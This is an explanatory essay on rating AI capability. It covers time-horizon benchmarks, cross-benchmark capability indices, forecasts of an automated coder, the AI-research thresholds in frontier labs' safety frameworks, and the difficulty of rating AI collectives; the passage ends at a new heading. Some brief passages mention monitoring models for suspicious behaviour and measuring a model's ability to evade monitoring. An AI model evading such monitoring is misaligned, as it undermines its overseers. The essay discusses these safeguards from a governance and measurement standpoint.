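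A human baseline for long tasks is expensive. Two people each attempting fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours, or $960,000 at $300 an hour. People would fail or give up on some tasks, and if only successful times count, the baseline would increasingly describe the most able and persistent people. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a related bias that could change even the estimated doubling time.

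A long task is also hard to keep self-contained. Someone who spends three months writing a program normally asks colleagues questions and changes the plan as customers respond, but an automatically graded test has to leave most of that out. And if a human baseline took six months to collect, AI time horizons would more than triple in the meantime at the current rate. So a rater testing for a "one-month" level will probably have to rely on estimates of how long tasks take people, or compare how far people and AIs get in a fixed number of hours.

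### Work that is easy to check

A horizon also depends on whether the AI can tell how well it is doing. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that public models with a good scaffold had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be about four times as long. The horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

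This is because the AI can write tests and keep improving its program until they pass. Mistakes rarely do lasting damage, because the next round of tests exposes them. Under the chain formula q^k, one failed step ruins the job, but here the AI can repeat that step. Easy checking also helps during training, since developers can automatically reward a model for work that passes.

The Redwood author tried this on two large software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on them, though it set some bad priorities, left out features and wrote some poor code. On a hard AI research problem, where it had to find good ideas and decide which ones to pursue, it made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. The scaffold could coordinate several AIs, so these results partly measure a collective's capability. METR's rule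 about indivisible tasks doesn't prevent this, because a scaffold can divide a large program in ways that a rater wouldn't call trivial.

Time horizons are shorter on ordinary work inside an AI company than on METR's tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In the spring, Redwood had estimated the gap at a factor of two or three.

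Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. He estimated models' METR horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for the same models in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. He concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do on real research.

Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as a forecast of ordinary office performance, and METR gives the same warning. But an 80% horizon is an unreliable basis for comparing test tasks with real ones. METR tries to make sure that its tasks can be solved, whereas researchers may give an AI a task that turns out to be impossible or badly described. If more than a fifth of the real tasks are like that, no AI can succeed at 80% of them, however short they are. Naam lists impossible tasks among the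 objections to his article. The gap between test and real tasks is less sensitive to this problem at the 50% horizon, where it is still about tenfold.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks have no human timings, and each is useful for only a short period. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, so a rater can't compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one on the same test. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitch many tests together with a single equation:

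score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. It requires only that enough models have scores on more than one benchmark.

For example, we can set the difficulty of an easy test to 0, and set α to 1 for both that test and a hard one. Model A scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. The equation predicts that B would score 98% on the easy test.

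Ho and colleagues used the scale to estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Epoch AI publishes a similar score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the ECI at 161, growing by 15 points a year.

The equation doesn't relate ECI to human performance. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a point is also arbitrary. An ECI of 161 therefore doesn't correspond to a percentile of engineers or a length of task. In principle, a rater could enter human test results as if a person were another model, but the result would depend on who took the tests. Experts in chemistry and in programming would get very different ECIs.

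The single number also doesn't capture jaggedness, so the score it predicts can be too low in one area and too high in another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard for employees. The index can show that one model is ahead of another, but turning a value into a capability level requires finding out what models at that value can do.

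### Placing the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has tried three ways to connect such measurements to its Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. At first it used METR's time horizon. Each forecaster guessed how long a horizon an AC would need, then extended the trend until it reached that length.

The required horizon was a matter of judgement. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because, the AI Futures Project explained at the time, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he then expected.

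*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will speed up, which can lead to vastly different dates. If Redwood is right that models already had a horizon of a year or more on easily checked software in March 2026, even at 50% reliability, then a long horizon on some kinds of code doesn't make human programmers unnecessary.

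In August the forecasters therefore added two other measures. Their favourite is coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI assistance. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = d × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift (U_now) of 2, a doubling time (d) of five months, and an uplift at AC (U_AC) of 20. That gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. The target matters less than it might seem, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds under four months. The present uplift matters more:

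| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | high end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

Both sources for that starting figure are biased. METR thought its study understated the benefit, because people who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much their own product helps them.

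A newer experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this is only the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 on one type of task. To measure total uplift, METR would need a chain of such comparisons going back to people with no AI, on a representative sample of a company's coding work.

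The other new measure is the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extend that relationship to guess how much a company would earn when it first has an AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition, and how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the inputs for each method himself, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before settling on his own uplift figures. After the forecasters weighed the methods together with other evidence, their median dates for the AC still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

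These forecasts were out of date within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

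They responded by making the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) their main milestone, and all of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods give dates from February 2027, if they keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate, to mid-2028, if they extrapolate the speed-ups that staff report.

METR's estimate is closer to what the milestones describe than a benchmark score is, because it concerns the effect on a company's progress. But it is much harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can rerun the time-horizon analysis with METR's published data, whereas outsiders have to largely trust the figure that moved these forecasts to 2027. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

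### The model or the model with its scaffold?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that resemble small video games without instructions. The system being tested has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup.

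Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct, but they describe different systems, one that solves ARC-AGI-3 and one that doesn't. A model needs software to show it the puzzle and carry out its moves, so there is no score for the model alone. A level therefore always applies to a model with a particular scaffold and budget.

To compare two models, the rater should give both the same setup, and Fable 5.2 is ahead when this is done. The adapted setup is more informative about what OpenAI could do with its model, because a company will use whatever software works best. Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% come from different setups, so comparing them would not help with either question.

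However, adapted setups need some limit. If engineers may rewrite the scaffold for every test, they can build their own solution into it, and part of the score then reflects their work. METR chooses the scaffold on practice tasks and then uses it on a separate set, which is a good safeguard. A rater can also try the adapted setup on unrelated work. If the system keeps its advantage there, the improvement is general. If not, the higher grade should apply only to puzzles of this kind.

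### Grading a current model

Claude Fable 5.2 was among the strongest public models in late 2026, so it is a good test of whether published results can support a grade. On Morris and colleagues' percentile scale, Competent starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and Expert at the 90th. Some of METR's results may come from other models, so this table overstates Fable 5.2's ability if it is weaker than the best of them and understates it if it is stronger.

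| Work | Published result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and optimisation | leading models usually match or beat METR's contractors | at least Competent |
| Theoretical physics | Fable 5.2 solved two open problems | Expert or higher on those problems, with no success rate |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 79% on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | no percentile |
| A research group's ordinary work | below Epoch's standard for employees | no percentile |
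| Designing AI evaluations | METR's staff found none useful | probably below Competent |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | worse than the people tested | probably below Competent |

We can grade Fable 5.2 Competent at programming with some confidence. It may well be an Expert, but showing that would require a distribution of programmers' scores, and METR's contractors are too few and too carefully selected to provide one. Epoch's standard can't be used as a percentile either, because its staff may be well above the median for their professions.

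A general grade has to hold for most cognitive tasks, but the six rows cover only a small part of that range and leave out social skills. Competent is a reasonable guess for the whole range, given how many kinds of work the model does, but the only general grade that the published comparisons with people clearly support is Emerging, the grade ChatGPT had in 2023.

The t-AGI scale looks easier to tie to benchmarks, because METR already measures in hours. METR's 50% horizon also matches Ngo's idea fairly well. If successful times are spread symmetrically around their geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, about half of the people who succeed at a ten-hour task take longer than ten hours. An expert given ten hours would therefore finish about half the time at best, and an AI with a ten-hour horizon would also finish about half the time. On checkable software tasks, the best public models would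 then be roughly level with experts who get 27 hours, which is more than three working days but far less than the 170 or so working hours in a month.

But t-AGI also requires the AI to beat experts on most cognitive tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If another field were two orders of magnitude behind software, its horizon would be 16 minutes. OpenAI's internal figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours for real research tasks, but those figures are for its own agents, not Fable 5.2. To give the model a single t, a rater would have to time experts at diagnosing patients, negotiating contracts and writing essays, and then have judges compare their work with the AI's. Until someone does that, "a few days" is a defensible rating only for software, and the right value for cognitive work as a whole could be anywhere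 from minutes to days.

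## How do AI companies set thresholds that trigger action?

A rater who can't settle Claude Fable 5.2's general grade can leave it open, but an AI company that has tied safety duties to a capability level has to decide whether its model has reached that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do once its models have them. All three frameworks cover AI that does AI research. Anthropic's reason is that faster AI research could bring on every other danger on its list very quickly.

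### The thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the current version in early December. The company considers its AI research threshold met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement:** Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period it has seen without such help (at least three model generations). Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

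OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company improve its models by a generation, as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

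Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it had two for machine-learning research. A model reached the acceleration level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still has critical levels for this work and now covers them together with misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

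| Threshold | What it rates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | one worker's skill, supplied to every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical (superhuman researcher) | one worker |
| OpenAI, Critical (a generation in a fifth of the time) | total effect on the company's progress |
| Anthropic, replacement | a workforce |
| Anthropic, acceleration | total effect on the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025 wording) | a workforce the size of one team |
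| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025 wording) | total effect on AI progress |

OpenAI's High level is probably much easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold. Adding one engineer for each researcher, as in the High level, would roughly double the staff. With the AI Futures Project's default exponent for coding labour (λ = 0.5), doubling the number of workers multiplies effective labour by only 1.4, and the effect on overall progress is even smaller.

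### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year of doubled progress therefore has to bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would take three years at the baseline rate.

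Researchers have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as usual, because they are only one source of progress.
2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
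3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x from the company's internal models. This is close to Cotra's estimate, which she calls very uncertain. On Greenblatt's scale of labour acceleration, a gain of this size would correspond to a 10x AI. He expected such an AI to speed up overall progress by about 3.2x rather than 2x, mainly because he assumed that a shortage of computing power would waste less of the extra labour.

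The policy's February wording could have meant either doubled progress or doubled productivity, and Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity. Under the assumptions in Cotra's first two steps, with algorithms responsible for half of progress, doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again, to exclude cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it, restoring the normal rate. AI would be responsible for half of the progress, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

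### A survey of sixteen people

Until February 2026, a model would reach Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research if it could do all the work of a single entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

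Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision on the next one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report covering Opus 4.6, published the same month, and found that the staff survey provided little evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think the report had adequately shown it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the case also rested on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal test suites.

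The survey does have an advantage over a benchmark in that it covers the whole job. Someone who has worked with the model for weeks knows whether it loses track of a project or picks pointless experiments. But these employees had to forecast what the model could do with tools that nobody had built, and they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

### A speed-up of 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company was using by 15 July. The new threshold was in effect by then, but the best task-based tests had saturated again. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

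Anthropic tested how well models could substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. These scores suggest full replacement was still some way off but don't show how far. Models might need months or years to master the last third of the test, and the parts of a researcher's job that the test leaves out might be harder.

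Code output per engineer was no better a guide. It had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The remaining case is acceleration, which Anthropic measures with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result depends heavily on when the faster growth is assumed to have begun. After Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic's figures showed growth 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and more than four times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the old trend.

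In the August report, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

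A difference of 0.03 is too small to settle the question, because METR's estimate for October had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The calculation also can't separate AI's contribution from that of more staff and computing power. People therefore had to use their judgment, and they could reasonably have decided either way.

### Crossing the line by expectation

The published estimates rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces them through Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested each new model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the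 same.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

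The two statements are compatible because the system card rates one model, while the prospectus describes the combined effect of all the company's AI, including unfinished models. Thousands of instances can speed up a laboratory even if none of them could do a researcher's whole job, so a company that watched only for a model that can replace a researcher could miss the speedup.

Relying on expectations also lets a company act sooner, because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. In the same prospectus, Anthropic admits that in the past it recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But with this approach, outsiders can't check the decision. Zinner notes that the company doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw, so METR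 could not publish them.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI had earlier warned that Astra might reach that level, then gathered more evidence and ran further tests before deciding. Critical here means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is much easier to demonstrate than a faster pace of research, because a tester can give the model a protected system and see whether it gets in. Faster research takes months to show up and has several possible causes.

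Astra was the first model at the Critical level in any category, so no OpenAI model was labeled Critical for self-improvement at the start of September.

Google DeepMind begins with early-warning tests and then makes what it calls a holistic assessment. This includes a systematic search for risks, a comprehensive analysis of what the model can do, and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). As at Anthropic, the company's own experts make the final judgment.

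### What the label changes

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several projects. It plans ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers. It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also aims to have an internal team that finds more ways around its models' safeguards than everyone in its public reward scheme combined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to pursue such goals whatever its competitors do.

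Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, which it does not promise to meet alone. It says developers at this level should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that their own chief executives couldn't get round the controls.

The label used to have stricter consequences. Before February 2026, the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it was certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that the company dropped this pledge partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

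Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or are close to having such models can make this argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. The definition of "highly capable" is another difficulty, because a model qualifies only if the company concludes that that specific model crosses the AI research threshold. In November the company crossed the threshold without naming any model that had, and it is still working out what follows from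 this.

### Triggers that need no capability level

Some newer proposals avoid labels. In November, for example, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested that companies should not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

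Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. It doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures:

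| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index, which is roughly a year of progress at the rate Anthropic's models improved until early 2026. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1 or o3. A company could also change its loss figure by training or testing a model differently. A limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan therefore favours using several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

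OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, when Astra was approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. The monitoring it introduced adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the safeguards depend on whether a model is still in research, in use by staff or publicly released, and the company reviews each model before it moves to another stage.

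Under these rules, OpenAI has to make a safety argument even if people can't agree on the model's capability level. Levels are still needed, because a reviewer has to know what the model can do to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### The case against vague thresholds

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three complaints about the Critical threshold. It argues that OpenAI certifies itself, since self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without external evaluators. It also argues that nobody can measure the threshold, because OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or "several months", and that the threshold comes too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The three-year figure depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the normal speed, seven months bring almost three years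 of progress, while three months bring fifteen months' worth.

The essay proposes that development should stop once METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months (about 340 working hours). This is much clearer but has its own problems. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from METR's 27 hours, a model would reach two months in about 13 months, around December 2027, more than a year after Anthropic declared its own threshold met. Human baselines for such long tasks hardly exist, and a time horizon measures an individual AI, so it could miss a speed-up from running very large numbers of them.

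The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly faults Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. It describes the April update as an improvement overall but the new governance section as thin.

Anthropic argues in its defence that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It used to fix tests in advance, but stopped in 2024 because they could miss new risks or trigger action too early, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The saturated tests of 2026 support this argument, since a policy that tied the threshold to a score on them would have triggered action in February, when even METR agreed that the risk was very low.

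But flexibility also lets a company change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic reworded this threshold in February, April and July 2026, then declared it met in November, before its current models had clearly met the conditions. This counts against the suspicion that a company will always decide in its own favour. However, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to stop training, so the declaration had much less serious consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier.

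Anthropic accepts that developers will disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide whose arguments are adequate. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. These evaluators could check the forecasts behind a decision like November's. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision.

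## Why is a collective so hard to rate?

Evaluators with full access to an AI company, including every internal forecast, could still lack a test of what its AIs can do together. They can rate one AI by giving it a task, timing a person on the same task and comparing the results. To do this with 100,000 instances, they would first have to decide which people and programs belong to the group, and they would have no suitable people to time.

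### Four hundred million hours

Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligent AI must outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. Nobody can hire that many experts for a ten-year test. A rater could instead pick a problem that a research field worked on for a decade, give the AIs only what the field knew at the start, and see whether they get as far. But current models' training data already includes the field's results. A model trained only on older text would avoid this, but it would be a different model from the one being rated, and probably a weaker one.

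Another shortcut is to add up the hours. If a working year has 2,000 hours, 20,000 experts work 400 million hours in ten years. Getting there from METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours takes about 24 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is roughly seven years, or until around the start of 2034.

This calculation is not a forecast, because a long task for one person and the parallel work of a team are different quantities. A time horizon counts the working time of one person, who would need 200,000 years to work 400 million hours, so no human time exists for a task of that length. Each member of the expert group works only 20,000 hours. The horizon that the AIs need depends on how the group's work fits together:

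| How the 400 million hours divide up | Horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one-hour jobs | 1 hour | none | already reached |
| Separate one-month jobs | 170 hours | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| One ten-year job for each expert | 20,000 hours | 9.5 | autumn 2029 |
| One job that nobody can divide | 400 million hours | 23.8 | early 2034 |

The same number of hours is consistent with any date from the past to 2034. Fourteen of the 24 doublings in the bottom row come from the number of experts alone, and a company can double its number of instances in an afternoon if it has the chips. The rows leave out the work of coordinating the instances. They also use a 50% success rate, whereas the definition requires an AI that reliably outperforms the experts.

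Even for a single AI, the doublings are not equal steps in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, but no scale of AI capability has units like that. It argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another.

A rater can still rank collectives without a human baseline. If this year's instances and last year's get the same problem, budget and deadline, the rater can see which group gets further. That would show whether a company's AI workforce had improved, but not whether it was near the level of a research field.

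### The price of a full trial

At $300 an hour, 400 million hours of expert time cost $120 billion, which pays for one group's attempt at one problem. By comparison, the science benchmark GPQA cost $100,000, and even that shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

The AI side is cheaper but still expensive. If each of 100,000 instances needs one chip that rents for $4 an hour, a year-long trial costs about $3.5 billion. The company would have to divert those chips from serving customers or training its next model. The trial would produce one result, but a rater needs results from dozens of tasks to say much about a class of work.

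A long trial would also be out of date by the time it ended. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents at that rate, measured at the prices customers pay. If this continued through a three-month trial, the researchers would be using about eight times as much AI at the end as at the beginning.

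The practical alternative is to test small groups and extrapolate. Suppose groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents work on copies of the same problem for a week and make 1, 3.2 and 10 units of progress. Each tenfold increase in agents multiplies progress by 3.2, which corresponds to an exponent λ of 0.5. At that rate, a group of 100,000 should make 100 units.

The extrapolation is fragile, however. If noise in the results means λ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the large group might do 6 to 16 times as well as the group of 1,000. It might also do no better, like Carlini's agents when they all ran into the same bug. Controlled experiments have so far used teams of about ten or fewer, so λ for large groups of agents is mostly a guess.

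### Who belongs to the workforce?

The boundary can be blurred, as it is in OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long the company's coding agents run. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour.

That figure includes the helpers that agents start for themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and warns that this doesn't mean an AI did three days of research in one. An agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

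The staff also did part of the agents' work, so a rating based on the results partly measures the staff. Over the six months before the September report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

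A rater can set the boundary of a collective by removing either the people or the agents. Removing the people tests what the agents can do alone, which is the test an Automated Coder has to pass. Removing the agents tests how much they add to the people's work, which a company needs to know to predict how fast its next model will arrive. The two results can differ greatly because people and agents make each other more useful.

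Both experiments are hard to run. VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that developers refused to join a METR trial because they would have had to work without AI for part of it. Companies also find substitutes for whatever they lose. In August, OpenAI restricted training experiments with its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week those experiments were using 59.2% fewer chips. Experiments with other models grew enough to use about 85% of the freed chips. So if a company gave up one model, the slowdown would show only how much better that model was than the next best use of its chips, rather than the model's full contribution.

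### The budget is part of the grade

A single instance can make good use of only so much computing power, but a company can always add more instances to a collective, so a collective's rating is nearly meaningless without a stated budget. The rating also needs a date, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of any fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small firm in 2036 could therefore do what a collective did in 2026 when only the richest companies could afford it, even if the individual instances were no more skilled.

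One solution is to give the AIs a budget equal to the cost of the people they compete with. This works for ten programmers, but for the research field the budget would be $120 billion. It is better to publish results at several budgets, such as $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, so readers can see whether more money still produces more progress.

A collective's budget can change quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by usage, used a little over $600 of AI a day. By October the median was $2,400, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect more expensive models or changes in the software around them, but ratings from August and October would still describe workforces with very different budgets.

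### 722 mathematics papers

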